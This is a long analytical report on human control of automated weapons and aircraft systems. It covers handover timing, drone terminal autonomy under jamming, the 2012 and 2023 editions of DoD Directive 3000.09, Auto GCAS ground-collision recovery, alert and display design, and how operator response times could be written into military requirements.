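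Mackiewicz (2026), in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, goes beyond a veto and calls for mandatory human verification of lethal actions, especially where civilians are likely to die, while accepting that commanders may have only seconds. This would be feasible in many attacks, but a crew with nine seconds to stop a missile would either verify almost nothing or fire too late.

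In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), a former US Army Ranger, thinks autonomous weapons may work in the open ocean or at high altitude, where there is little to confuse them, but wants people to decide in close ground combat. In 2009 he gave an order to fire in Afghanistan that wounded two of his own men. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team had all pointed to the same place. He believes software might have helped by flagging contradictions, but not by making the decision. The case is an odd argument for human judgment, since a person made the wrong decision. It is better evidence that whoever decides needs a source of information that can contradict the others.

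### Restricting weapons that leave no time

A third group would restrict the weapons themselves. Human Rights Watch has sought a ban on fully autonomous weapons since 2012. *Meaningful human command* notes that the International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that select and attack people. Supporters can argue that an operator with no time to judge is not a safeguard. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023) similarly argues that a person was never in control if the system's design never gave them enough time and awareness to intervene.

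The strongest objection to requiring human judgment in each engagement comes from defensive weapons. A Phalanx gun has two to four seconds to stop a missile that might kill many of the crew, so the requirement would in effect ban it. The Red Cross's proposal largely avoids this problem because the gun targets missiles, not people. But the gun can still kill people if it mistakes an aircraft for a missile. A narrower restriction would allow automatic fire only where such a mistake is unlikely, for example at very low, fast contacts in a sector closed to aircraft.

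Restrictions also make more sense when the attacker chooses the pace. In September 2026, witnesses told the US Congress that human approval may not be enough to control decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Keating writes that Maven, an AI command system, helped US forces strike 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. One was an elementary school in Minab, probably hit because of outdated data. That strike killed more than 150 people.

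A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but people can spend longer than that on each, since many can work at once and may start days earlier. Checking each target for ten minutes would take about 167 hours of work, or 21 people working eight hours each. Unlike an incoming missile, a building will usually still be there ten minutes later. Time is short in such a campaign mainly because of how many targets commanders want to hit and how many people they assign to check them. Outdated data is one of the easier limits to warn about, because software can show how old a record is. After the strike, Palantir, the company behind Maven, changed the system to review the underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation.

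### Which engagements leave enough time?

Close-in guns and defenses against rockets, mortars, and very fast sea-skimming missiles leave too little time for a useful handover. People have to decide beforehand where and when these weapons may fire, and cancel that permission when conditions change. They need a warning when an aircraft is about to enter the area or when identification has stopped working.

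Ballistic missiles leave a trained crew enough time to answer one question it has prepared for. Few friendly aircraft fly like a ballistic missile, so the main danger is a false track. Confirmation from a separate sensor would help the crew more than a few extra seconds.

A warning and a veto can help most against aircraft and slower cruise missiles, because the crew may have a minute or more and friendly or civilian aircraft are easy to confuse with the target. If the system flags an uncertain identification early, someone can call the aircraft, ask another ship or wait for the contact to turn. Requiring approval is reasonable while the contact is far away, but the crew should settle in advance what happens if nobody answers the request.

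Warning time varies more for attack drones than in the other cases. A defender has time to think after spotting a drone several kilometers away, but not after hearing it overhead. On the launching side, the drone can easily warn its operator a minute before it reaches a boundary, if the radio link still works.

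## What happens when a drone loses its operator during an attack?

When jamming or terrain cuts a drone's radio link, the operator can no longer steer it, and any onboard software takes over. Many drones then crash or drift away. A drone with terminal autonomy, the ability to follow and strike a target chosen by a person over the last stretch without its operator, continues the attack, and nobody can call it off. This matters little if the link fails a second before impact, when the operator would have had no time to react anyway, but much more if it fails half a minute earlier or if the drone also finds its own targets, as the Russian V2U reportedly does.

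### Why links fail close to the target

*Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, calls the link to the operator the critical weakness of today's unmanned systems. Electronic warfare, terrain, distance and the curvature of the Earth can all cut that link.

Several of these get worse as the drone nears its target. A jammer is a transmitter that drowns out the operator's signal. If it stands near the target, its signal grows stronger as the drone approaches, while the operator's grows weaker. Terrain gets in the way as the drone descends. Suppose that the operator's antenna is 5 meters above flat ground and 10 kilometers from the target, and that a row of trees 15 meters tall stands 100 meters in front of the target. A straight line from the antenna over the treetops passes about 15 meters above the target, so the drone drops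 out of sight of the antenna at that height. How far it still has to fly depends on the angle of its dive:

At 45 degrees: 15 / sin 45° ≈ 21 m

At 10 degrees: 15 / sin 10° ≈ 86 m

At 20 meters per second, the drone would cover those distances in about one second and about four seconds. Radio waves bend a little around obstacles, so a real link would fade less abruptly. A strong jammer could cut the link much farther out.

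### What passes to the drone

In Ukraine, an operator using terminal autonomy flies the drone by video and chooses a target on the screen. Software then follows the target from one image to the next and steers the drone toward it. If the signal fails, the drone keeps following the same target until it hits something.

This transfer is much faster than a handover to a person, because the software may already be steering when the link fails. But the software receives very little of what the crew knew. CSIS reports that a typical strike with one small drone, flown through a camera on its nose, takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone watching the sensor and electronic warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who decides whether to attack. The commander may know that a friendly patrol is due on the road, or that villagers use the building next door. The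 software has only an image to follow, without the reasons for choosing it. Bainbridge's plant operators also lacked a picture of recent events when they took over, but given time they could build one, which a simple image tracker cannot do.

### How common is terminal autonomy, and does it work?

According to CSIS, drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine, and Ukraine fields about 400 types and uses hundreds of thousands a month. The paper describes automatic target recognition and navigation assistance as already routine there in 2026.

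Target recognition and navigation assistance are different from terminal autonomy. The first may only highlight a vehicle on the operator's screen, and the second may only help a drone reach the right area without satellite positioning. The share of drones that can finish an attack alone could therefore be much smaller than the word "routine" suggests. CSIS does not estimate that share, and it gives no figures for how far from the target links usually fail or for hit rates with and without terminal autonomy. It also complains of "marketing noise" about autonomous drones.

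Hit rates would in any case be hard to interpret without knowing how much jamming the drones faced. Suppose a drone without terminal autonomy hits its target in half of the attacks in which the link holds, and never when the link fails. Suppose also that terminal autonomy is exactly as accurate as the operator, so a drone with it hits half the time whether or not the link holds.

| Attacks in which the link fails | Hits per 100 attacks without terminal autonomy | Hits per 100 attacks with it |
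|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45 | 50 |
| 60% | 20 | 50 |
| 90% | 5 | 50 |

The same software raises the hit rate by a ninth in the first row and multiplies it by ten in the last. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise either result. A hit rate may also leave out attacks in which the operator never managed to select a target, and may count a hit on the wrong vehicle as a success. The useful figure would be the share of drones that hit the selected target after losing the link, from tests or combat records that someone other than the seller had checked.

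### The V2U

The V2U is a Russian attack drone that CSIS calls fully autonomous. CSIS says Russia has come closest to a drone that can work out for itself how to achieve a goal, which would include planning its route, navigating without GPS, finding and identifying a target, and choosing how to strike it. CSIS thinks Russia has moved faster partly because it does not observe the ethical and regulatory limits that Western countries do.

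The paper is inconsistent about how far Russia has got. It says nobody has fielded full autonomy of this kind, but later says Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine". Both could be roughly true if the V2U performs most of these steps but not all, or performs them unreliably. CSIS does not report how many V2Us Russia has used, how often they find a target or how often they choose the wrong one. The claim that the V2U selects targets itself is also hard for outsiders to check. They can tell from a wreck what cameras and computer the drone carried, but not necessarily whether someone had chosen its target beforehand.

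If the V2U works as described, jamming its link doesn't transfer control from the operator to the drone, because the operator gave up control at launch. The last human decision was to send the drone to a certain area, perhaps with instructions about what to look for. With Ukrainian terminal autonomy, a person has at least seen the target.

### What the operator can still do

During a single attack with terminal autonomy, an operator can move through all three positions that Human Rights Watch described in 2012. The operator is in the loop while choosing the target, and on the loop once the software is tracking the target and the operator can still break off the attack. If the link fails, the operator is out of the loop, and the drone continues the attack just as it would if the operator had decided not to intervene.

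A drone often sends video and receives commands on separate radio channels, and one can fail before the other. If only the command channel fails, the operator may see a civilian step into view and be unable to intervene. If only the video fails, an order to abort might still reach the drone, but the operator can't see whether to give one. If both fail, the operator can radio a warning to friendly troops nearby, and may have to send a second drone to find out what the first one hit.

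The longer the drone flies alone, the more the operator has lost. The following table is based on the assumptions that the drone flies at 20 meters per second and that new people enter the danger area at random times, on average one every ten minutes.

| Where the link fails | Time the drone flies alone | Distance a person walks in that time | Chance that someone new arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behind trees, in a steep dive | 1 s | 1 m | 0.2% |
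| Behind trees, in a shallow dive | 4 s | 6 m | 0.7% |
| 500 m from the target, because of jamming | 25 s | 35 m | 4% |
| 2 km from the target, because of jamming | 100 s | 140 m | 15% |
| Nowhere: the drone searches alone for 20 minutes | 20 min | 1.7 km | 86% |

Even with a perfect link, an operator needs time to react. Drivers take about three seconds on average to respond to a takeover request, and a drone operator would probably need at least as long to notice a civilian, understand the danger and abort. In three seconds the drone covers 60 meters. If the link fails within 60 meters of the target, it was probably too late for the operator to abort anyway. If it fails 500 meters out, the operator loses about 22 seconds in which they could have changed their mind.

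Operators may call off an attack for reasons other than new arrivals. The target may turn out to be an ambulance once the drone is close enough to show the vehicle's markings, or soldiers may raise their hands. The tracker may also shift to another object, for example when the target passes behind a tree and a similar vehicle comes out on the other side. An operator watching the video could see the shift and correct it. Like the Patriot computer in 2003, the drone may register no fault, because it is still following something that looks like the target.

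Jamming lengthens the time a drone flies without its operator and also makes the choice of target less reliable. An operator who expects to lose the signal 500 meters from the target has to choose it from farther away, when it is smaller on the screen and harder to identify.

A drone could instead break off whenever its link failed. That would preserve the operator's veto, but it would also let any jammer stop the attack. Suppose the link fails in 600 of 1,000 attacks, and an operator with a working link would have called off one in 100 of those. Breaking off every time would prevent six bad strikes and abandon 594 that the operator would have completed. An army under attack is unlikely to accept that result when the only people nearby are enemy soldiers. In a village, an operator might want to call off far more than one in 100 attacks, so breaking off could prevent many more bad strikes.

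### How this differs from older missiles

Armies have long used fire-and-forget missiles, which home in on their targets without further help after launch and cannot be called back. US policy treats these missiles as semi-autonomous because a person identified the target before launch. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) equates this class with having a human in the loop. A drone that follows a selected target after losing its link also fits the description of a semi-autonomous weapon.

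Some homing missiles involve less human input than a drone whose operator has already selected the target. These missiles lock on to a target only after launch, so the crew relies on firing them at a place and time where the seeker is likely to find only the intended target. In the second Patriot shooting of 2003, the seeker found an American jet instead. An operator who selects a target on live video from a drone often has a better view than that crew had, so terminal autonomy does not necessarily give people less control than these missiles do.

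One difference between firing a missile and operating a drone is whether the person chooses when human control ends. Soldiers who fire a missile know that they cannot call it back, and can wait until they are certain of the target. A drone operator may select a target provisionally, expecting to check it on the way in, and then lose the link unexpectedly because of enemy jamming or terrain. The operator has then unintentionally made an irrevocable decision. Training operators to treat every selection as final would remove this difference, but they would lose the advantage of a closer look.

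The number of wrong strikes also depends on how many drones finish their attacks alone. If 100,000 did so each month, and one in 1,000 of them struck something the operator would have spared, there would be 100 wrong strikes a month. These numbers are invented, but Ukraine uses enough drones to make this scale conceivable, whereas guided missiles are usually too expensive to use in such quantities.

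Software also makes it easier to let a weapon find its own targets. Engineers who wanted a missile to search for tanks, rather than home in on one that had already been chosen, have traditionally had to design a different weapon. A drone that already has a camera, a computer and software for recognizing vehicles may need little more than an update to make the same change. Two drones can therefore look identical even though a person chooses the target for only one of them.

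### The US rule on lost communications

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the first edition of Directive 3000.09, set a rule for semi-autonomous weapons carried by unmanned platforms such as drones. If communications were degraded or lost, the weapon must not "autonomously select and engage" any target that an authorized operator had not already selected. The drone could finish the attack it had begun, but if its target disappeared, it could not look for another.

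Even in 2012, the rule allowed exceptions. A weapon had to meet it to go through the ordinary approval process, but one that didn't could still proceed if three senior officials approved it before formal development and again before fielding.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced the first edition, omits the sentence, but several other provisions still address much of what it covered.

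| What an attack drone does after losing its link | 2012 edition | 2023 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Continues toward the target the operator selected | Ordinary approval | Ordinary approval |
| Is designed to look for a new target | Senior approval, because it breaks the rule on lost communications | Senior approval, because it has an autonomous mode |
| Shifts to another object by mistake | The design must prevent this | A failure, which the design must make unlikely and limit in its effects |

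The 2023 edition defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to engage only targets an operator has selected. A weapon with any mode in which it is meant to select targets itself does not qualify for the ordinary process. On this reading, the old sentence was redundant, which may be why the drafters removed it. Breaking Defense (2023) quotes Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official responsible for the policy, describing the changes as "relatively minor clarifications and refinements".

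The new edition is stricter in one respect. Both editions let an operator select a "specific target group" instead of a single target, but only the new one defines the term. It covers a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not all tanks of a given model. So if a drone loses contact with its operator and loses track of its target tank, then attacks another tank of the same model elsewhere, it has chosen a new target. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 edition, considers this definition the most significant clarification in the new edition, writing in *NOTEWORTHY*.

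The 2023 edition also requires a weapon to complete its attack within the time, area and other limits that its commander intended. If it cannot, it must end the attack or get further input from the operator. A drone that has lost its link can only end the attack. But the requirement helps only if the drone can detect that it has gone outside those limits, and it may fail to detect this when its tracker has shifted to the wrong vehicle.

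The new edition omits the plain instruction to design for the moment when the link fails. The remaining definition depends on what the weapon is intended to do, while the deleted sentence concerned what it actually does without its operator, which engineers can test by cutting the signal and watching. Scharre does not mention the deletion in his commentary on the new edition. Neither does Human Rights Watch (2023) in its review, although it objects to the removal of several references to "control", including one to losing control of a weapon to unauthorized parties. An official told the group that this wording had raised questions about how control differed from judgment.

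Military demand may make the old sentence hard to restore. An article in War on the Rocks, an online journal of military affairs, argues that autonomous weapons are increasingly critical because US forces may have to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. The author wants the emphasis to be on the human judgment that authorizes force before a weapon is deployed. A commander who accepts that argument will think a weapon most needs to keep working when it loses its link.

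The directive's text may already be changing. In a memorandum of June 5, 2026 (NSPM-11), the president ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by September 3, and to review it every year, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. The update was still pending in late July, when *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) discussed what it should change. In August, the Department of War's official list of directives, *DoW Issuances*, still showed the January 2023 edition, which is the latest text confirmed to be in force and does not contain the 2012 sentence. A law passed for the 2024 fiscal year requires the Pentagon to notify the congressional defense committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and explain the reasons, according to the Congressional Research Service.

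## Which designs and training make a handover safer or unnecessary?

A handover fails when operators need more time to take over than the situation allows. Better alerts help them notice sooner that they must take over. Displays, shared control and practice can help them understand what is happening, but most of the evidence comes from small simulator experiments. The remedy with the best record in real operations is automation on some fighter jets that takes control from the pilot for a few seconds and returns it once the aircraft is safe.

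### Alerts

A driver who is reading is more likely to notice a vibrating seat than a light on the dashboard. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, a purely visual takeover request delayed drivers more than any other factor. In *Driver response times to auditory, visual, and tactile take-over requests*, Petermeijer, Doubek and de Winter (2017) tested 101 people in a driving simulator while they read, talked on the phone or watched a video. Participants reacted faster to sound and to vibration than to a visual signal. Contrary to the researchers' expectation, sound did not work badly for people on the phone.

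A staged warning starts mildly and becomes stronger if nobody responds. UN Regulation 157 requires cars to escalate a takeover request within four seconds and to add a warning the driver can feel. Staging is suitable when the driver has ten seconds to take over, but in an emergency that leaves only three, the strongest warning has to come first.

Alerts do little to help operators understand a problem. The crew of Air France 447 had many alarms but never worked out that the aircraft had stalled. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007), a review of drone control, describes an experiment in which sound alerts improved performance only on the tasks they concerned, while automating a task also improved performance on the operator's other tasks.

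### Displays that show the automation's limits

If a display shows that the automation is nearing its limits, a person can start preparing before any alert. In *Presenting system uncertainty in automotive UIs* (Helldin and colleagues, 2013), 59 drivers used an automated car in simulated snow. Those who saw a continuous indication of how well the car could still drive itself took over faster when necessary than the others, even though they spent more time looking away from the road. They also trusted the car less.

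This kind of display only works if the automation can estimate its own uncertainty. Snow degrades a car's sensors in ways that software can measure. But the Patriot computer that reported a nonexistent missile in 2003 had detected no problem, so a display would have shown no uncertainty.

A display can also help after the takeover request. Eriksson and colleagues projected colored lanes or arrows onto the simulated road for 25 drivers. The drivers did not react sooner, but more of them chose correctly between braking and changing lanes.

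Aids that recommend an action can make decisions worse when they are wrong. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) describes a simulated battle in which participants chose which enemy to engage and with which unit. Some saw a plain list of possible pairings with facts such as distances. Others received a ranking, the top three options or a single recommendation. Correct recommendations made decisions faster and more accurate. Wrong recommendations sharply reduced accuracy, but wrong information in the plain list did not. The drop was larger when the aid was right 80 percent of the time than when it was right 60 percent, presumably because people had learned to rely on the more reliable aid.

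A weapon display should show the evidence as well as the computer's conclusion. On the Vincennes, a visible altitude trend would have contradicted the reports that the airliner was descending. But with only a few seconds left, an operator may have no time to weigh evidence and will probably follow the computer's recommendation.

### Sharing control instead of switching it

In haptic shared control, the driver and the computer steer through the same wheel. A motor pushes the wheel toward the computer's planned path, and the driver can yield to the force or resist it. The driver can feel what the automation is doing, and a designer can make the force fade gradually during a handover instead of stopping abruptly.

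Mulder, Abbink and Boer (2012), in *Sharing Control with Haptics*, tested shared control with 42 drivers on simulated curves. The car's peak deviation from its path was 11 percent smaller than in manual driving, and drivers reversed the wheel 16 percent less often. Full automation reduced the deviation by 35 percent but left the driver only to supervise. Shared control achieved about a third of that reduction while keeping the driver involved. The experiment used ordinary curves, so any benefit in emergency takeovers is an inference.

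Shared control requires hands on the wheel, which rules out most of what people want an automated car for. The driver and the steering motor can also work against each other if they steer in different directions. Shared control has little use in a decision to fire a missile, because the missile is either launched or not. A crew could share the earlier work of tracking and identifying contacts with the automation, but one of them still has to make the final choice.

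### Giving tasks back during quiet periods

Adaptive automation varies how much the machine does according to the situation or the operator's performance. In a 1996 experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, people flew a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while automation monitored the engines. They often failed to notice when the automation missed an engine fault. After 40 minutes, the researchers had some of them monitor the engines by hand for ten minutes, then switched the automation back on. Over the remaining 40 minutes, this group caught significantly more of the automation's failures than people who were not given the task back.

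Automation can also stay off until people need it. Parasuraman and colleagues cite a study of military air traffic controllers who had a computer aid for planning descents. Their workload was lower when the aid came on only in heavy traffic than when it was always on. In another experiment, people supervised a drone and a ground robot. For one group, software began identifying targets only if they had noticed fewer than half of the changes on a map. That group then noticed more changes than people who got the software's help regardless of their performance, and both groups did better than people without it.

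The operators in that last experiment were overloaded, so the 1996 result is more relevant to long, quiet watches. An air defense crew might, for example, identify contacts by hand for ten minutes every hour.

The main difficulty is timing. Parasuraman and colleagues warn that detecting a change in someone's performance can take from tens of seconds to many minutes, which is too slow for a missile engagement. Operators may also be unable to predict what the system will do next. Every returned task is a small handover, and returning one just as an attack begins would make the situation worse. Letting operators decide when to take a task back avoids the unpredictability but gives them another decision to make.

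### Practice with surprises

In 2018, Annemarie Landman and other Dutch researchers tested whether less predictable practice would help pilots handle surprises. In an earlier experiment, airline pilots had handled stalls well when they expected them but less well when they did not. Twenty pilots practiced dealing with control problems in a simulator, using a largely unfamiliar aircraft model. Half practiced with varied problems that were hard to predict, while the others practiced the same responses in a fixed, predictable way. All then faced an unexpected new problem that called for the same principles, and the pilots whose practice had been unpredictable applied them better.

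The size of the benefit is uncertain because each group had only ten pilots. The experiment also did not follow the pilots over months or years, so it cannot show how long the benefit lasts. Surprise training is meant to improve the ability to diagnose a failure, and Casner, Geven and Recker's tests of airline pilots suggest that this ability fades faster than manual skill. If so, pilots would need to repeat the training fairly often, with new scenarios each time, because colleagues soon tell each other about the old ones.

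Upset-recovery training teaches pilots to recover from stalls and extreme attitudes. Since March 2019, US airlines have had to include it in simulator training, along with full stalls and flying without reliable airspeed, the problem that began the Air France 447 accident. These requirements cover some of what that crew had not practiced. But if the instructor announces each exercise, pilots learn the recovery without practicing how to recognize that they need it.

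Weapon crews may need a better understanding of the automation before they can benefit from surprises. Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019) interviewed 29 Patriot soldiers for *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems* and asked them to rank eight problems by how much they could harm a mission. The soldiers ranked incomplete understanding of how the system works highest, with an average score of 6.9 out of 8. Accepting the computer's recommendations without critical thought scored only 3.0, although Hawley considered it central to the 2003 shootings. The soldiers with the most technical training seemed more worried about it, but the groups were too small for a firm comparison. People may have to know a system well before they see the danger of trusting it.

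### Taking control from the pilot

Fighter pilots sometimes fly undamaged aircraft into the ground because they black out in a hard turn, lose their sense of which way is up, or concentrate too long on a target. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* cites US Air Force statistics that attribute 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. A warning cannot help an unconscious pilot. Whitcomb, Processor and colleagues (2011), in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test*, concluded that any further large drop in accidents would require systems that take control as well as warn.

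The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the Air Force began using in 2014, doesn't need the pilot to respond. Skoog's 2009 slides, *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, describe how it works. The computer compares the aircraft's position and motion with a stored terrain map and keeps simulating an escape in which the aircraft rolls until its wings are level, pulls up at 5 g and climbs. The system doesn't intervene while the simulated escape clears the ground. At the last moment when the escape would still work, the autopilot flies it and then returns control to the pilot. The pilot can also override the system.

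This return of control is also a handover, but an easy one, because the pilot gets back a climbing aircraft with its wings level and usually has time to recover before having to act.

### How the designers chose the moment

The three priorities for the designers of the ground collision avoidance system (GCAS) were, in order, to do no harm, not to impede the pilot, and to prevent collisions. Preventing collisions came last because, as the FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS Introduction* explains, pilots turn off a system that keeps interrupting them, and it then protects nobody.

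A calculation shows why a warning is more intrusive than an automatic recovery. If an F-16 is diving at 45 degrees and 250 m/s, a 5-g pull-up at constant speed uses up this much height:

(250² / 9.81) × ln[(5 − cos 45°) / (5 − 1)] ≈ 450 m

The aircraft is losing 177 meters of altitude every second. An automatic recovery can wait until it is about 450 meters above flat ground, plus a margin for the roll and errors. A warning that gives the pilot five seconds to respond has to sound about 880 meters higher, at roughly 1,330 meters. A pilot who normally starts pulling up at 1,000 meters would therefore hear the warning on every attack, but the automatic recovery would not activate.

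The designers measure the remaining margin as "available reaction time", meaning how much longer the recovery can be delayed before it is too late. Time is a better measure than height, because 600 meters is ample in a shallow descent and very little in a steep dive. Test pilot Billie Flynn told Aviation Today (2018) that extensive testing had shown an alert pilot could still prevent a crash with 1.5 seconds left, but no later. The designers can therefore assume that a pilot who hasn't reacted by then is in trouble.

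Test crews approached that limit gradually, flying at a mountain with at least four seconds of available reaction time, then three, two and finally 1.5 seconds. The tests included more than 1,600 automatic recoveries in over 141 flight hours, according to Wright-Patterson AFB's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing*. Crews also flew low over the desert to check that the system did not intervene unnecessarily.

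To avoid doing harm, the system switches itself off if it cannot verify its own data. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification Roadmap*, propose a way to judge whether a version for small civilian aircraft would make flying safer overall:

risk ratio = collisions with the system / collisions without it

For example, if a fleet would have had 100 collisions without the system, and the system prevents 90 but causes two, the ratio is (10 + 2) / 100 = 0.12. A ratio above 1 would mean that the system causes more collisions than it prevents. LeClair and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX accidents as examples of a safety system causing crashes. They would allow no more than one erroneous activation that creates a risk of collision per 100,000 flight hours in cruise, and one per 10,000 near airports.

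### How many aircraft and pilots has it saved?

Auto GCAS has saved at least 12 F-16s and 13 pilots, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division said in December 2026, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). In 2018 the count was seven aircraft and eight pilots.

The count covers only successes, so it doesn't measure how often the system intervened unnecessarily or failed. The individual cases are convincing, though. In one, a student in the Arizona Air National Guard lost consciousness in a hard maneuver and the aircraft headed for the ground. The system rolled it upright and began to pull up, and the student woke and pulled harder. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that the system can prevent 98 percent of fatal F-16 crashes of this kind, but 12 saves are far too few to support that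 figure.

The F-35 has had the system since 2019, and the US Navy is about to install it on two types of jet, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*. Israel is also buying it for its F-16s. After one of its F-16s crashed into the sea in January 2026, Taiwan asked the US Air Force to speed up installation, according to *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026) in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報.

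Larger aircraft need a different design because they cannot pull up as hard. In *Multi-Trajectory Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Flight Tests (Project Have ESCAPE)*, Trombetta (2016) tested software that predicts three or five escape paths, including turns, and acts only when all of them are about to be blocked. In flight tests with a Learjet and simulated terrain, three paths were enough if all of them included a climb.

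Airliner manufacturers were unenthusiastic in 2018. Boeing told Aviation Today that it saw no safety benefit and preferred to leave pilots in full control during such maneuvers. Some smaller aircraft now have a system that can land them in an emergency. The system, which had activated itself, made its first real emergency landing in Colorado after the pilots reported losing cabin pressure, according to AIAA's *Autoland System Completes First Emergency Landing of a Civil Aircraft* (2026).

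### Could the same idea work for decisions to fire?

Auto GCAS can use maps made in advance because mountains do not move. Trombetta reports that the space shuttle's radar measured terrain height to within about 9 meters. Some older maps were wrong by hundreds of feet and would have made the system much less reliable. The system also doesn't need to infer the pilot's intent, because practically no pilot wants to hit the ground. A mistaken intervention usually just interrupts a maneuver.

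Avoiding other aircraft is harder than avoiding the ground because they move and their pilots make choices. The Air Force has helped develop a system that does both. AFRL described it as near transition to service when Auto GCAS had saved ten aircraft. Friendly jets could coordinate their escapes with each other, but not with an enemy. Defense Daily's *USAF Test Pilot School And Lockheed Martin Collaborate On Automatic SAM Avoidance* describes a project to make fighters dodge surface-to-air missiles automatically. Such a system has to deal with a hostile weapon, but dodging in response to a false alarm does little harm.

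The decision to fire has no safe default like the climb, because shooting is disastrous if the target is an airliner and so is holding fire if it is a missile. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues similarly write that systems which act unless a person vetoes them can work well for shutting down a nuclear reactor in an emergency, but are dangerous in military command, where the situation is uncertain and people act with intent.

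The idea applies better to stopping a shot than to firing one. An interceptor could abort automatically if its seeker found something that did not behave like the intended target. In the second Patriot shooting of 2003, the crew launched at a supposed ballistic missile, but the seeker found a jet flying far more slowly. Like Auto GCAS, an automatic abort could wait until late in the flight, when it would have better information than the crew had at launch. A mistaken abort could let a real missile through, so automatic aborts would suit only cases where the target's behavior differs greatly from what was expected and the interceptor can measure the difference reliably. An automatic abort would not have helped on the Vincennes, where the missile hit the aircraft the crew had aimed at.

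## How can response times be written into military requirements?

The designers of Auto GCAS could design the system around a measured limit of 1.5 seconds for the pilot's reaction. The main US rules for weapons give no such figure for operators. They require that people be able to intervene, but let each program decide how quickly. To show that operators can meet the limit it sets, a program must test at least dozens of people who don't know what is coming.

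### What human systems integration asks of a program

Human systems integration is the engineering discipline that fits a system's design, crewing and training to what people can do. DoD Instruction 5000.95, issued in 2022, makes it part of a Pentagon program manager's job. The discipline covers seven areas: human factors engineering, manpower, personnel, training, safety and occupational health, force protection and survivability, and habitability.

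If operators respond too slowly, a program can improve the display, add a second operator, select people differently or train them longer. It can later lose that improvement by cutting training, as the Army may have done with Patriot crews after 1991. The instruction does not set a time limit. A written limit would show the effect of such a cut, because crews would have to pass the same test afterwards.

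Under MIL-STD-46855, contractors analyze each critical task, including the information the operator needs, the decision that follows and the time available. They then use a timeline analysis to check whether the tasks fit into that time. MIL-STD-1472 (edition H, 2020) covers the design of displays, controls and alarms. Its times in seconds mostly concern the machine, such as how soon a screen must react to a keypress. It leaves operator times to the individual project, as does Britain's Defence Standard 00-251, which has a similar purpose.

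A timeline analysis can easily produce a figure that is too low. Suppose that a ship's air defense weapon fires unless its operator stops it. When the weapon is unsure what a contact is, it sounds an alert 30 seconds before launch. The analyst estimates how long each step takes the operator:

| Step | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the alert | 2 s | 1 s |
| Find the contact and read its data | 5 s | 2 s |
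| Check another source | 7 s | 3 s |
| Decide | 3 s | 2 s |
| Press the control | 1 s | 0.5 s |

The means add up to 18 seconds, but about half of all responses would take longer than that. If the steps vary independently and the total follows a bell curve, the time within which 95 percent of operators finish is:

Standard deviation: √(1² + 2² + 3² + 2² + 0.5²) ≈ 4.3 s

95th percentile: 18 + 1.645 × 4.3 ≈ 25 s

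That leaves five seconds before launch. But people who are slow at one step may be slow at all of them. In the worst case, the standard deviations add directly, giving 8.5 seconds, and the 95th percentile rises to 32 seconds, after the launch. Only a test with real operators can show which figure is more accurate.

Until recently, a program could have made such a figure a key performance parameter, a threshold that would put the whole program under review if missed. These parameters were part of the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System, through which a council of senior officers approved the services' requirements. In August 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered an end to that system. The services now approve most of their own requirements, while the council ranks the military's main operational problems and a new board matches them with funding. A service can therefore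 adopt a requirement for operator response time without waiting for joint approval, but fewer outsiders can ask why it has left one out.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The 2023 edition of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires designers to leave commanders and operators room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. Tan notes that this phrase has no agreed definition. In 2016, US diplomats told the United Nations that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgment depends on the circumstances. Tan lists the time available to engage as one of those circumstances.

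The directive is more specific about the interface. Trained operators must be able to understand it readily, for example by clearly seeing which actions are theirs and which the system will perform. It must also give transparent feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. On the Patriot batteries of 2003, a display that met the first two of these requirements might have reminded the tactical director that readying the launchers would let the computer fire.

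The directive does not specify how much time an operator must be given to respond when a weapon reaches the limits set by its commander and requests input instead of ending the attack. A weapon that requested input two seconds before impact would satisfy the wording, although hardly anyone could give a considered answer in that time.

In fact, the directive sets no response time anywhere. It comes closest in its definition of an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, whose operators must be able to stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". This implies an inequality:

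time to notice + time to decide + time for the stop command to work < time until unacceptable damage

The definition applies even when the weapon has failed, so the operator may have to notice the problem without an alert. But it does not specify how much damage is unacceptable or what share of operators must act in time.

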